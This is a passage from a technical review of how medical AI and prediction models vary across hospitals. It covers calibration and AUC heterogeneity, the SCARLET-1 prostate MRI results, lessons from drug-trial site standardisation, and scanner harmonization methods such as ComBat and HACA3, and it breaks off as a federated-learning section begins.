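Few imaging models have been tested at enough sites to give a useful prediction interval, so one of the best examples comes from a model that uses patients' clinical data. The model predicts whether a patient admitted with COVID-19 will die in hospital. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of it on 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The cohorts ranged from 25 to 25,056 patients, with a median of 283, and the average age in each ranged from 45 to 71.

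The pooled AUC was 0.77, with a prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87, so performance at a new hospital could range from weak to good.

Calibration was much worse. The pooled observed-to-expected ratio, which is the number of deaths that occurred divided by the number the model predicted, was 0.65, with a prediction interval of 0.23 to 1.89. At the ends of that interval, the model predicts more than four times as many deaths as occur or about half as many, so a hospital could not know in advance whether the model would overstate or understate the risk.

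The researchers also estimated the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out by the right amount and lower when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. The slope was 0.50, with a prediction interval of 0.34 to 0.66. Since the whole interval is below 1, the predictions would be too extreme at nearly any hospital, and moving them all towards the average would probably help everywhere. The observed-to-expected ratio can't be safely corrected the same way at every hospital, because scaling every prediction down by a third would correct the ratio at the average hospital but worsen it where the model already predicted too few deaths.

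The pandemic was probably an unusually hard case because treatments changed within months and hospitals differed greatly in how ill patients had to be for admission. The performance of most diagnostic models should vary less across sites.

### How much of a fall comes from the patients

An AUC can fall at a new site even if the model's predicted risks there are exactly right. For example, a model might sort patients into two equal groups and correctly give one a 5% risk of disease and the other a 40% risk, for an AUC of 0.75. At another hospital, it might correctly give the two groups risks of 15% and 25%, for an AUC of 0.58. The AUC is lower because the second hospital's patients are more alike in risk, which makes it harder for any model to separate those with the disease from those without it.

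To work out how much of a fall comes from this, researchers can calculate the AUC that a model would have at the new site if its predicted risks were correct. Write $p_i$ for the predicted risk of patient $i$. The chance that patient $i$ has the disease and patient $j$ does not is then $p_i(1-p_j)$, and

$$\text{AUC}_{\text{expected}} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)\,w_{ij}}{\sum_{i \neq j} p_i(1-p_j)}$$

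where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $p_i$ is higher than $p_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The calculation uses only the predictions at the new site and needs no diagnoses. If the expected AUC is lower than the AUC in the development data, the difference comes from case mix. If the measured AUC is lower still, the remaining difference comes from the model, or from the new site measuring or labelling things differently.

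Van Calster and colleagues report a study that tested 104 models for cardiovascular disease on new patients. The median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in the new data. Adjusting for differences in patient characteristics raised the second figure to 0.68, so case mix explained about a third of the fall. This is roughly what one would expect, because the new data came from clinical trials, which usually admit a narrower range of patients than ordinary practice. The other two thirds is more serious, because it suggests that the models ranked the new patients less well than they should have.

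Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, reports an AUC of 0.813 in 600 men for software that looks for significant prostate cancer. The AUC was significantly lower for men under active surveillance, whose doctors monitor a known low-risk cancer instead of treating it. These men have already been selected once and are probably more alike than men having a first scan, so a lower AUC does not prove that the software reads their scans less well. A hospital where many of the scans are for surveillance should still expect a lower AUC.

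### Why calibration varies more than AUC

Van Calster and colleagues conclude that calibration is usually more sensitive than AUC to differences between places and periods. This is because many differences between sites move all the predictions, or all the outcomes, in the same direction. Suppose better treatment halves every patient's odds of dying. The patients' risks stay in the same order, so the AUC barely changes, but a model built before the improvement now predicts nearly twice as many deaths as occur. A scanner that raises every score by the same amount has a similar effect. The AUC falls only if a difference changes the order of the patients or makes them more alike.

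A more sophisticated algorithm does not prevent miscalibration when the patient population changes. Van Calster and colleagues describe models built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals to predict kidney injury during a hospital stay. The models used several methods, including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks. Over follow-up to 2012, their AUCs stayed at around 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk as the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

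A hospital can repair poor calibration more easily than a poor AUC. It can fit a new baseline and slope to the model's scores using its own patients, but this leaves the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. In *From bedside to bench*, Si, Collins and colleagues (2026) advise developers to expect that a tool built in one locality may need recalibrating or updating elsewhere.

### Imaging models at many hospitals

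For a long time, most of the evidence on imaging models came from comparing an internal test with an external one. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) is a systematic review of 83 such studies covering 86 algorithms. Performance was lower on the external data for 70 of the 86 algorithms, by at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of them and by at least 0.10 for 21. The reviewers found no feature of the studies that predicted the size of the drop. These figures show how far performance typically drops outside the development sites, but measuring how much it differs from one outside hospital to another requires testing the same model at many of them.

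Some multi-site tests have been reassuring. *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*, a British study from 2025, tested a commercial tool on the prostate MRI scans of 252 men from six sites. The AUC was 0.91 overall and at least 0.83 at every site, regardless of the scanner's age or magnet strength. At a threshold chosen in advance, sensitivity was 95% and specificity 67%, compared with 99% and 73% for radiologists supported by a specialist team. But the study averaged only about 42 men per site, too few to tell a site with a true AUC of 0.85 from one with 0.95.

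The largest test so far is SCARLET-1, which a team led from Radboud University Medical Center published in *Radiology* in October 2026. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Prostate Cancer Detection on MRI towards Population-Based Screening* (Saha, Bosma and colleagues, 2025) described the plan beforehand. An earlier version of the prostate cancer AI had outperformed 62 radiologists on scans from four European centres, but its training scans came from only three Dutch centres. The team developed the new version, PI-CAI-2B, with 18,371 scans from 26 cities in 14 countries. They then tested it on men from three clinical trials: PRIME, which recruited men with suspected cancer in 18 cities, and two screening trials, STHLM3-MRI in Stockholm and IP1-PROSTAGRAM in London.

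Men with a clear scan usually do not have a biopsy. No biopsy or follow-up could confirm the result for about 33% of the men in PRIME, 67% in Stockholm and 59% in London. The researchers therefore measured how often the AI agreed with the diagnosis reached in ordinary care, which for many of these men was the consensus of at least two expert radiologists. They compared this with an estimate of how often an average radiologist would agree, based on the 62 radiologists in the earlier study. A high score means that the AI can stand in for an average radiologist, but it does not show that the AI finds cancers that radiologists miss.

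The averages were good. Yesil (2026), in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening*, gives these results:

| Trial | Men | AUC | Agreement with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRIME | 476 | 0.86 | 83.0% |
| STHLM3-MRI | 1,108 | 0.89 | 87.9% |
| IP1-PROSTAGRAM | 390 | 0.84 | 87.7% |

The results by site were much more mixed. Across 25 sites, the AUC was at least 0.90 at eight (32%) and below 0.80 at seven (28%). Age, ethnicity, cancer location and baseline risk changed the AUC by only 0.02 on average. Image quality mattered far more, with an AUC of 0.88 on the best scans and 0.78 on poor ones.

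Some of the spread between sites must be due to chance. PRIME had about 26 men per city. If nine of 26 men have significant cancer and the true AUC is 0.86, the standard error is almost 0.09. Even if the AI worked equally well everywhere, roughly a quarter of sites that size would have a measured AUC below 0.80 and a third would have one above 0.90, which is close to what the study found. Larger sites would vary less by chance, so the real differences may still be substantial, but we can't tell how large they are from the counts of good and bad sites. A random-effects analysis could estimate them by subtracting the variation due to chance, as in the example of ten hospitals.

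The evidence for an effect of image quality is more convincing, since it comes from comparing groups of scans pooled across sites. But poor scans probably cluster at certain hospitals, which may also differ in their patients and in how reliably their radiologists reach a diagnosis, so Yesil goes a little too far in calling image quality the decisive factor. Henkjan Huisman, who led the research, names a hospital's expertise and patients as factors alongside its images in ZorgKrant's *Prostaatkanker nauwkeurig opgespoord door AI*.

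Poor scans are common even where hospitals follow most of the recommended protocol. *Quality of prostate MRI in early diagnosis* describes a survey of Dutch hospitals, which complied with 79% of the technical recommendations on average. Reviewers rated the quality as inadequate in 31% of the scans that used a contrast injection and 51% of the shorter scans without one, which are the type PI-CAI-2B takes as input.

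The choice of threshold caused further differences. In *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI*, Hall (2026) compares the AI with radiologists in two screening trials, using a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 73% to 76% and a specificity of 88% to 90%. In Stockholm, the AI found about 26% more high-grade cancers than the radiologists but would have more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In London, it found about as many cancers as the radiologists and would have cut unnecessary biopsies by more than 19%. The AUC was higher in Stockholm, so choosing a site by AUC would have meant choosing the one where the AI increased unnecessary biopsies.

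In the Stockholm trial, men had an MRI scan only after a blood test suggested a raised risk, while in the London trial the scan was a first-line test. The radiologists may also have differed in how readily they recommended a biopsy. A different AI also had trouble with screening. *AI Prostate MRI Misses Specificity* summarises a 2025 study by Langkilde and colleagues in which it was less specific than radiologists in a screening population. *CONTEXT-PCa* (2026) describes a plan to add clinical information to PI-CAI-2B without altering the model, with some patients set aside to recalibrate the scores and choose new thresholds.

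### What drug trials do about sites

Drug trials that measure their results with scans have the same problem. If a trial judges a cancer drug by whether tumours shrink, a scanner that makes tumours look larger could distort the result. The US Food and Drug Administration, in *Clinical Trial Imaging Endpoint Process Standards* (2018), asks companies to decide how much standardisation a trial needs beyond the hospitals' usual practice, and to record their methods in an imaging charter.

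Many trials require a site to qualify before it scans its first patient. To qualify, staff scan a phantom, an object of known size and composition, such as a plastic cylinder with inserts of known density, and send the images to a central laboratory. The laboratory knows what the scan should show, so any discrepancy comes from the scanner or its settings. Staff may scan the phantom again during the trial, especially after an upgrade. A phantom is much simpler than a patient, though, and some image-processing software may treat plastic differently from tissue.

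All sites then follow a common imaging protocol, with written definitions of whatever else they record. The definitions matter because clinicians can interpret the same variable differently. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of 2,407 women with ovarian tumours, examined by 40 clinicians at 19 hospitals. The share of women recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% across clinicians, and a follow-up survey found that the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

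Trials often send the images to a small group of readers who do not know which treatment each patient received. This central reading removes a large source of variation. In another study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, eight radiologists judged from the same 100 liver MRI scans whether a tumour had invaded small blood vessels, and their AUCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.74.

*Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), the international guideline that drug regulators use, also known as ICH E9, advises researchers to allow for differences between centres when they analyse a trial. It also advises them to randomise patients separately within each centre, so that every centre has similar numbers on the drug and on the comparison treatment. If the drug works overall, researchers should check whether its effect varies between centres, which statisticians call treatment-by-centre interaction.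 The guideline warns that a test for this has low power, meaning that it often misses real differences, because companies choose the size of a trial to detect the overall effect. AI studies that report no significant difference between sites may also have missed real differences.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

Write $c_j$ for a constant offset at centre $j$, such as a scanner that adds 2 mm to every tumour. If $\mu$ is the average outcome without the drug and $\beta_j$ is the drug's effect at that centre, then treated patients average $\mu + c_j + \beta_j$ and untreated patients average $\mu + c_j$. The difference is

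$$(\mu + c_j + \beta_j) - (\mu + c_j) = \beta_j$$

The offset cancels, and nobody needs to know how large it was.

A diagnostic model has no untreated group whose scores could be subtracted to cancel a site's offset. Suppose a patient's score at site $j$ is $g + c_j$, where $g$ is the score they would have had on the development scanners and $c_j$ is the site's offset. The model raises an alert when $g + c_j$ exceeds the threshold $h$, or equivalently when $g > h - c_j$, so the offset has the same effect as changing the threshold. In the Swiss mammography study, the ten-point gap meant that the clinics with Philips machines were in effect using a threshold ten points higher than the others.

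The analogy does hold for the AUC at a single site. It compares diseased patients with healthy ones from the same scanner, so a constant offset cancels as it does in a trial. Variation in AUC between sites therefore corresponds to treatment-by-centre interaction, while variation in calibration corresponds to the raw centre offsets that trials are designed to remove. This also helps explain why calibration varies more. The offsets no longer cancel when researchers pool patients from several sites before calculating the AUC, as the pneumonia results from NIH and Mount Sinai showed. Calculating the AUC within each site and then averaging avoids this problem.

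Some scanner effects remain in a trial even after the control group's results are subtracted. For example, a scanner that blurs small tumours so much that they cannot be measured hides part of the drug's effect at that centre. Poor prostate scans may affect an AI in a similar way, since a constant offset could not have lowered its AUC from 0.88 to 0.78 within a single site. Site qualification would help most with effects like these.

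Researchers can use radiologists as a control group for an AI by comparing how both read scans of the same patients at the same site, as the SCARLET-1 team did in Stockholm and London. The result then depends on the radiologists as well as the AI. Unnecessary biopsies rose at one site and fell at the other, so an average of the two would describe neither site. Trial statisticians would call this change of direction a qualitative interaction.

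After a trial, doctors can prescribe a drug even at hospitals that don't check their scanners with phantoms, because the drug acts on the patient's body. An AI model's results depend on the scan every time someone uses it, so tests on images from carefully run trials may make the model look better than it would be in routine use. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model can also get worse when a new site measures things more carefully than the development sites did, because the model learned from the less careful measurements.

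## First view: make the data from different sites alike

Organisers of drug trials reduce scanner differences in advance by using phantoms and a common protocol. Brain-imaging researchers often can't, because they want to combine scans that many hospitals took years ago for other purposes, so they correct the data afterwards. This correction is a form of harmonization, which means adjusting acquisition, images or measurements so that data from different sites become comparable.

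This view's supporters are mostly brain-imaging statisticians and the consortia that pool scans from many countries. They regard much of the difference between sites as measurement error. If a scanner makes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, look 0.1 mm too thin, it probably does so for nearly everyone. Researchers can therefore estimate the error from a group of scans and subtract it from each measurement. The remaining differences should be mostly biological and easier to detect. If scanner differences double the variance of a measurement, a study that ignores them needs about twice as many people to detect the same effect, even when every site has the same mix of patients and healthy people.

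Preparing scans carefully and in the same way does not remove the differences between sites. *Regional brain morphology and current antidepressant use* reports on the 32 cohorts in the depression group of ENIGMA, a consortium that pools brain scans from around the world. The cohorts measured their scans with the same software, followed the same protocol and checked the results by eye. Differences between sites remained because the scanners and scan settings differed, so the group corrected for them with a method called ComBat.

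### The ComBat model

ComBat comes from genetics, where laboratories use small chips called microarrays to measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. They process the samples in batches that differ for technical reasons. Earlier corrections for these differences needed more than 25 samples per batch, and most studies had far fewer, according to Boston University's *‘Combatting’ Batch Effects When Combining Batches of Gene Expression Microarray Data*. Johnson, Li and Rabinovic published ComBat in 2007, and it also works for small batches.

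Statisticians at the University of Pennsylvania brought ComBat to imaging by treating each scanner as a batch. In *Statistical harmonization of multi-site diffusion tensor imaging data with ComBat*, Fortin, Parker and colleagues applied it to scans of 210 people aged 8 to 18 from two sites. Diffusion tensor imaging is a type of MRI that tracks how water moves through the brain's wiring. ComBat removed variation linked to the site and made it easier to detect the regions known to change at those ages. According to the university, the team also found evidence that pooling such scans without harmonization can do more harm than good, and ComBat performed best of the methods they compared.

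ComBat works on features, which are measurements that software has already extracted from the images, such as the thickness of one region of the cortex. For feature $g$ of person $j$ at site $i$, the model is

$$Y_{ijg} = \alpha_g + X_{ij}\beta_g + \gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}\,\varepsilon_{ijg}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ijg} \sim N(0,\sigma_g^2)$$

Here $\alpha_g$ is the overall average of the feature. $X_{ij}$ holds the person's covariates, such as age and sex, whose effects researchers want to keep, and $\beta_g$ holds the size of those effects. The site adds a constant $\gamma_{ig}$ to everyone's measurement and multiplies the individual variation $\varepsilon_{ijg}$ by $\delta_{ig}$. ComBat estimates these two site terms and removes them in three steps.

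It begins by fitting a regression to the data from all sites, with a separate term for each site. Because of those site terms, the regression estimates the effect of age by comparing people of different ages at the same site. ComBat then subtracts the value expected for each person and divides by the typical variation:

$$Z_{ijg} = \frac{Y_{ijg} - \hat\alpha_g - X_{ij}\hat\beta_g}{\hat\sigma_g}$$

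At each site, the average of $Z$ is the first estimate of the site's shift, $\hat\gamma_{ig}$, now in units of $\hat\sigma_g$, and the standard deviation of $Z$ is the first estimate of its spread, $\hat\delta_{ig}$.

These estimates are unreliable at a site with few scans, so ComBat borrows strength from the other features. A scanner that makes most regions look thin probably makes any given region look thin too. ComBat assumes that a site's shifts across features follow a normal distribution, and estimates its mean $\bar\gamma_i$ and variance $\tau_i^2$ from the data, an approach that statisticians call empirical Bayes. With $n_i$ scans at the site, the improved estimate is a weighted average:

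$$\gamma^*_{ig} = \frac{n_i\tau_i^2\,\hat\gamma_{ig} + \delta_{ig}^{*2}\,\bar\gamma_i}{n_i\tau_i^2 + \delta_{ig}^{*2}}$$

The more scans a site has, the more weight ComBat gives to that site's own data for the feature. ComBat improves the estimate of the spread in a similar way, but with an inverse gamma distribution, to get $\delta^*_{ig}$.

Finally, it removes the shift and the spread, and adds back the average and the covariate effects:

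$$Y^{\text{ComBat}}_{ijg} = \frac{\hat\sigma_g}{\delta^*_{ig}}\left(Z_{ijg} - \gamma^*_{ig}\right) + \hat\alpha_g + X_{ij}\hat\beta_g$$

### One region at two sites

Suppose researchers measure the thickness of one region of the cortex in 36 people at each of two sites. The regression gives an average thickness of 2.50 mm at age 50 and a loss of 0.005 mm per year, with a typical variation $\hat\sigma$ of 0.10 mm. The average age is 40 at site A and 60 at site B. Let $\tau$ be 0.2 at both sites.

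| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Average measured thickness | 2.60 mm | 2.40 mm |
| Thickness expected at that age | 2.55 mm | 2.45 mm |
| Estimated shift for this region, $\hat\gamma$ | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average shift over all regions, $\bar\gamma$ | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Shift after borrowing strength, $\gamma^*$ | +0.44 | −0.40 |
| Spread, $\delta^*$ | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Average thickness after ComBat | 2.56 mm | 2.44 mm |

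At site B, $n\tau^2 = 36 \times 0.04 = 1.44$ and $\delta^{*2} = 1.44$, so the region's own estimate (−0.5) and the average over all regions (−0.3) get equal weight, and $\gamma^*$ is −0.4. With only four scans, the region's own estimate would get a weight of 10%, and $\gamma^*$ would be −0.32.

Suppose a 60-year-old at site B has a measured thickness of 2.30 mm. The standardised value is $(2.30 - 2.45)/0.10 = -1.5$. Subtracting the shift of −0.40 gives −1.1, and dividing by the spread of 1.2 gives −0.92. Converted back to millimetres, the adjusted thickness is $2.45 - 0.092 \approx 2.36$ mm.

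Before the adjustment, the two sites differed by 0.20 mm, of which age explained 0.10 mm. Afterwards they differed by about 0.12 mm. ComBat kept the age difference and removed most of the scanner effect. Some of the scanner effect remained because borrowing strength pulled both shifts towards the average for other regions. If the researchers had left age out of the model, ComBat would have treated the whole 0.20 mm as a scanner effect and removed most of the age difference too.

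ComBat applies the same shift and stretch to everyone at a site. It cannot correct errors that vary from person to person or restore detail that a blurred scan never recorded.

### Repairs to the model

The original ComBat model assumes that age has a linear effect. This fails in studies that cover the whole lifespan, since the brain grows in childhood and shrinks in old age. At a children's hospital, the gap between the line and the children's real average would look like a scanner effect, and ComBat would remove it. ComBat-GAM replaces $X_{ij}\beta_g$ with a smooth curve fitted to the data.

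Covariates can also affect how much people vary. For many brain measurements, the spread differs between men and women and changes with age. If one site scans mostly men and another mostly women, ComBat gives both the same spread and so removes a real difference. Gardner, Shinohara and colleagues (2025), in *ComBatLS*, let the typical variation depend on the covariates:

$$\log \sigma_{ijg} = \zeta_g + X_{ij}\eta_g$$

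They tested this on 28,619 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, by assigning them at random to three invented sites with male-to-female ratios of 1:1, 1:4 and 4:1. There were no scanner effects to remove, so any change that harmonization made was an error. A person's centile is their position in the population, as on a child's growth chart. ComBatLS changed the centiles less than ComBat or ComBat-GAM did for nearly all of 208 brain measurements. The exceptions were some measurements of cortical thickness, whose spread depends less on sex.

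ComBatLS probably has only a small benefit over ComBat-GAM in real data. Gardner and colleagues harmonized 55,237 scans from 51 studies with each method, and both removed the differences between studies about equally well. The median study effect (Cohen's $f^2$) fell from 0.082 to 0.013 to 0.014. The average person's centiles differed by only about a third of a point between the methods. Even so, switching methods moved 42% of people into or out of the extreme 5% on at least one measurement, which could matter if doctors used centile charts to flag individuals.

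Researchers must also refit ComBat whenever a new site joins, which changes the harmonized data from every other site. In *ComBat-Predict enhances generalizability of neuroimaging models to new sites*, Xin, Gardner and colleagues (2025) keep $\hat\alpha$, $\hat\beta$ and $\hat\sigma$ from the original sites and estimate only $\gamma$ and $\delta$ at the new one. This can be done without access to the other sites' data, and a handful of scans from the new site can be enough.

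To test this, they used cortical thickness measurements from 505 people in a large American study of Alzheimer's disease. They counted each combination of hospital and scanner set-up as a site, which gave 64 sites with 3 to 20 people each. They left out one site at a time, harmonized it with ComBat-Predict, and got results close to those of ordinary ComBat fitted to all 64, even for the smallest sites. This shows that the shortcut works as well as ComBat, but not that either method recovers the true thickness, which was unknown.

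Xin and colleagues also trained a model on 63 sites to predict thickness from age, sex and diagnosis, and found that its errors at the remaining site were smaller after harmonization. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the errors were almost certain to shrink. ComBat-Predict estimates how far the new site's data deviate on average from the values expected from the original sites, then subtracts that difference.

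Their test of brain charts is more useful. They built a reference from 12,396 healthy adults in 45 studies and compared it with people at 30 sites of the Alzheimer's study. Without harmonization, the average centile of healthy people at those sites was well away from the expected 50 in many regions. When the researchers used each site's healthy volunteers to estimate its shift, the averages came much closer to 50. Some of these sites had only a few healthy volunteers, though an earlier team had found that a new site needed more than 100 scans for stable centiles.

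Other versions of ComBat correct differences in how features correlate with one another (CovBat), handle repeated scans of the same person (Longitudinal ComBat), or let hospitals fit the model together without sharing patient data (distributed ComBat).

### Harmonizing the image

ComBat usually adjusts measurements after software has extracted them, which is too late if an unfamiliar scanner has made the software fail. It also doesn't help a person or model that works from the image. Image-level methods change the image so that it looks as if it came from a different scanner.

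DeepHarmony makes scans alike with a neural network that learns from pairs of scans of the same people, taken in two different ways. Since both scans show the same anatomy, the network learns to change only the appearance. The drawback is that collecting these pairs usually requires travelling subjects, people who are scanned at several sites. Hays, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* that such data are almost never available.

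HACA3 does not need pairs. It encodes each image's anatomy, contrast (how bright each tissue looks) and quality separately. To harmonize a scan, it combines the patient's anatomy with the contrast of a scan from the target site to generate a new image. Its developers trained it on ten people from each of 21 sites. Hays and colleagues trained an improved version, HACA3+, on 996 people scanned on 132 scanners at 64 sites. HACA3+ can also fill in parts of the head that one scan missed, but only if another of the patient's scans shows them.

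Every image HACA3 produces is synthetic, so it may remove or distort something real. Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*, list this risk as the main drawback of image-level methods.

Researchers can also apply ComBat directly to images. Treating every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as a feature gives the model so many shifts to estimate that it becomes unstable, while treating the whole image as one feature misses scanner effects that vary across the brain. Superpixel-ComBat instead groups neighbouring voxels of similar brightness into clusters of at least 27 voxels, and estimates a shift and a spread for each cluster. *Spatially-informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction* (2026) also uses the position of voxels, and compares its method with ordinary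 ComBat across 58 scanners.

Coleman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington’s disease*, adapted the method for studies without travelling subjects. They used scans of 538 people on six scanners, from three studies of Huntington's disease, an inherited disease that destroys brain tissue. They picked one healthy volunteer from each scanner, all of the same sex and similar age, and treated the six as one person scanned six times. They estimated the scanner effects from 16 such groups. A version with four closely matched groups, resampled many times, worked less well.

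On one scanner, standard software for separating grey from white matter made systematic errors on 97% of scans before harmonization and on none afterwards. Harmonization also made the disease easier to see. Among people with Huntington's disease who had no motor diagnosis yet, the area of significant tissue loss in the right putamen, which the disease damages early, grew from 1,489 to 3,862 voxels. The analysis of the unharmonized scans used the same people and also adjusted for scanner, so the comparison was fair. But a larger significant area isn't necessarily more accurate. Superpixel-ComBat also assumes that the matched volunteers differ only by chance. If healthy people at one site really had different brains from those elsewhere, the method would treat that difference as a scanner effect.

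### Two comparisons with opposite results

Lu and colleagues compared neuroCombat (the imaging version of ComBat), DeepHarmony and HACA3 on scans of 39 healthy people. They scanned each person twice in one session on the same Siemens scanner, using two different scan settings, GRE and MPRAGE. Both scans showed the same brain, so any difference in the measured volumes was an error. The researchers used scans from 12 people to train DeepHarmony and fit neuroCombat, and tested all three methods on the other 27. HACA3 had not been trained on any scans from this study.

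They also simulated a disease by shrinking the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in the MPRAGE images. They then tested how clearly each method could detect the loss when comparing a normal GRE scan with an altered MPRAGE scan. The last row gives the effect size, the average change divided by its spread. It was 6.39 when both scans were MPRAGE and needed no harmonization.

| | No harmonization | neuroCombat | DeepHarmony | HACA3 |
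|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average volume difference, 11 regions | 9.1% | 6.2% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Difference in cerebellar white matter | 31.7% | 24.1% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Difference in hippocampus | 3.6% | 4.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Effect size of simulated shrinkage | 2.54 | 1.90 | 3.33 | 5.69 |

NeuroCombat removed the average difference between the two settings in most regions but left large differences for individuals, as expected from a method that gives everyone the same shift. Results were worse when it borrowed strength across regions, with average differences of 6.7% to 8.0%, probably because the change of setting affected regions in opposite directions. Cerebellar white matter looked larger on GRE than on MPRAGE, and the putamen looked smaller, so the average shift fit neither region well.

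The most worrying result came when the researchers fitted neuroCombat directly to the scans with simulated disease, without the separate training group. Every MPRAGE scan had a shrunken hippocampus and no GRE scan did, so neuroCombat treated the shrinkage as an effect of the scan setting and removed it completely.

HACA3 was clearly the best of the three harmonization methods. Lu and colleagues also measured the original images with SynthSeg, software trained on artificial images with widely varying contrast. Without any harmonization, SynthSeg's volumes differed by an average of about 2.3% across the 11 regions, less than with neuroCombat or DeepHarmony. The researchers conclude that harmonization remains necessary because eight of the 11 regions still differed significantly. That may be true for research on subtle changes, but most of the improvement came from using a more tolerant tool.

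Scholten, McMaster and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Evaluation of neuroCombat and Deep Learning Harmonization for Multi-Site Magnetic Resonance Neuroimaging*. They analysed 164 scans of people aged 7 to 21, some of whom had been exposed to alcohol before birth. The scans came from a scanner in Edmonton and from one in Calgary, before and after the Calgary scanner was upgraded. Without harmonization, seven of ten brain regions showed significant differences between sites. NeuroCombat eliminated all seven differences, while HACA3 on its own eliminated none. Lianrui Zuo, who led the development of HACA3, worked on both studies, so loyalty to a method is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

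The two studies used very different tests. Scholten and colleagues estimated neuroCombat's site shifts from the same scans on which they then looked for differences between sites. NeuroCombat makes the adjusted averages of the sites nearly equal, so it was bound to do well on this test. HACA3 didn't have this advantage, and its developers had trained it only on adults. Scholten and colleagues had no scans of the same people on several scanners, so they couldn't check which method came closer to the true volumes. Lu and colleagues could, but only for healthy adults and two settings on one scanner, so their results may not apply to children or to scanners from different makers. Hays and colleagues cite another 2026 comparison, by Ho and colleagues, in which HACA3 again outperformed neuroCombat.

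Scholten and colleagues also looked for an effect of alcohol. With no harmonization or with neuroCombat alone, the exposed group had a significantly smaller right superior frontal gyrus, a region at the front of the brain. After HACA3, with or without neuroCombat, the difference was no longer significant, but its estimated size fell by only 8% to 14%. It lost significance because the estimate became less certain or because the correction for testing several regions affected it more.

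### Checking that the scanner effect has gone

When the true volumes are unknown, researchers often check harmonization with a classifier trained to recognise the site. If it can no longer identify the site from the harmonized images, they conclude that the scanner effect is gone.

Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*, showed that testing harmonization with a classifier trained on the original images can be badly misleading. They used 1,112 brain scans from 17 sites and ten sets of harmonized images from seven methods. A classifier trained on the original images identified the site with an accuracy of 0.95, where guessing would give 0.06. Its accuracy fell to 0.25 on images from HACA3, but a new classifier trained on the HACA3 images reached 0.75, and one that used only the number of pixels at each brightness reached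 0.71. The original classifier had failed because the images looked unfamiliar, although they still contained much of the information about the site. Blurring the images also cut the original classifier's accuracy, to 0.07, although blurring does not harmonize images.

The result also varied with the random starting point used in training. When Islam and colleagues retrained the same classifier from different ones, its accuracy on the images from one method (CycleGAN) ranged from 0.13 to 0.59.

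Harmonization may have worked even if the site can still be identified from the images. The outline of the head alone identified the site with an accuracy of 0.73 to 0.86, partly because sites scan different people and position them differently, and a good method should preserve that outline. Islam and colleagues also built most of the methods themselves without tuning them, so their study is a better test of site identification as a check on harmonization than of the methods themselves.

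Coleman and colleagues used the stricter check in their Huntington's study, training new classifiers on the harmonized images. Accuracy at identifying which of the six scanners produced an image fell from 0.74 to 0.39, compared with 0.17 for guessing. Superpixel-ComBat therefore removed much of the scanner effect, though a stronger classifier might have detected more of what remained.

### Pooling data and running a fixed model

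Most of these studies were meant to detect group differences in pooled data. Fortin and colleagues looked for the effects of age, Coleman and colleagues for those of Huntington's disease, and Scholten and colleagues for those of alcohol. Lu and colleagues wanted consistent volumes when a hospital changes its scan settings between a patient's visits. The brain charts of Gardner and of Xin are closer to clinical use because they compare one person with a reference. None of these teams tested whether harmonization improved the AUC or calibration of a previously trained diagnostic model at a new hospital.

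ComBat is harder to use in a hospital that is running a diagnostic model than in a research study. Researchers who pool data usually know who has the disease, so they can include the diagnosis as a covariate and protect its effect. The hospital does not know the diagnosis yet. If it fits ComBat to its ordinary patients and the disease is common among them, the adjustment will remove part of the disease's effect and make patients look healthier than they are. Xin and colleagues avoided this in their brain charts by estimating each site's shift from healthy volunteers only, and Coleman and colleagues did the same with their matched groups. A hospital could do this too, but it would have to scan healthy people or find enough suitable scans in its archive, and repeat the process after a scanner upgrade.

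HACA3 requires less work from the hospital because it needs no training on local data, and the trained model converts a scan in about three minutes. But a diagnostic model trained on real images would then receive synthetic ones, and someone would have to test whether it works correctly on them.

The best evidence that harmonization can help a fixed tool comes from the Huntington's study, where standard software failed on 97% of scans from one scanner. Harmonizing the images ended the software's systematic errors without any retraining. Coleman and colleagues mention that another program, CAT12, could already process those scans without harmonization. They did not want to use it for one scanner only, because results from different programs are hard to compare. A hospital that only needs correct answers for its own patients could have switched programs.

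## Second view: train one model on data from many sites

Supporters of a second view want to keep the differences between sites in the training data, whereas harmonization treats them as errors to remove. If a model learns from images taken on dozens of scanners, a feature that works on only one of them causes errors on the rest, so training pushes the model towards signs of disease that look much the same everywhere. In this view, models fail at new hospitals because their training data covers too few kinds of scanner and patient, and the remedy is to add more. The argument can fail when the site predicts the label, as it did in the pneumonia data from NIH and Mount Sinai.

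Few hospitals have enough patients to supply this variety alone. They could send their images to one place, but *Clinical AI in Radiology* explains that privacy laws, such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe, require safeguards and formal approval for any transfer of patient data. The laws do not forbid sharing, but many hospitals can't or won't go through the process. Supporters therefore propose federated learning, in which sites train one model together by exchanging model updates while each site keeps its own patient data. According to *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*, pooling the data can work just as well in ideal conditions, but federated learning still works when pooling is impossible.

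### Federated averaging

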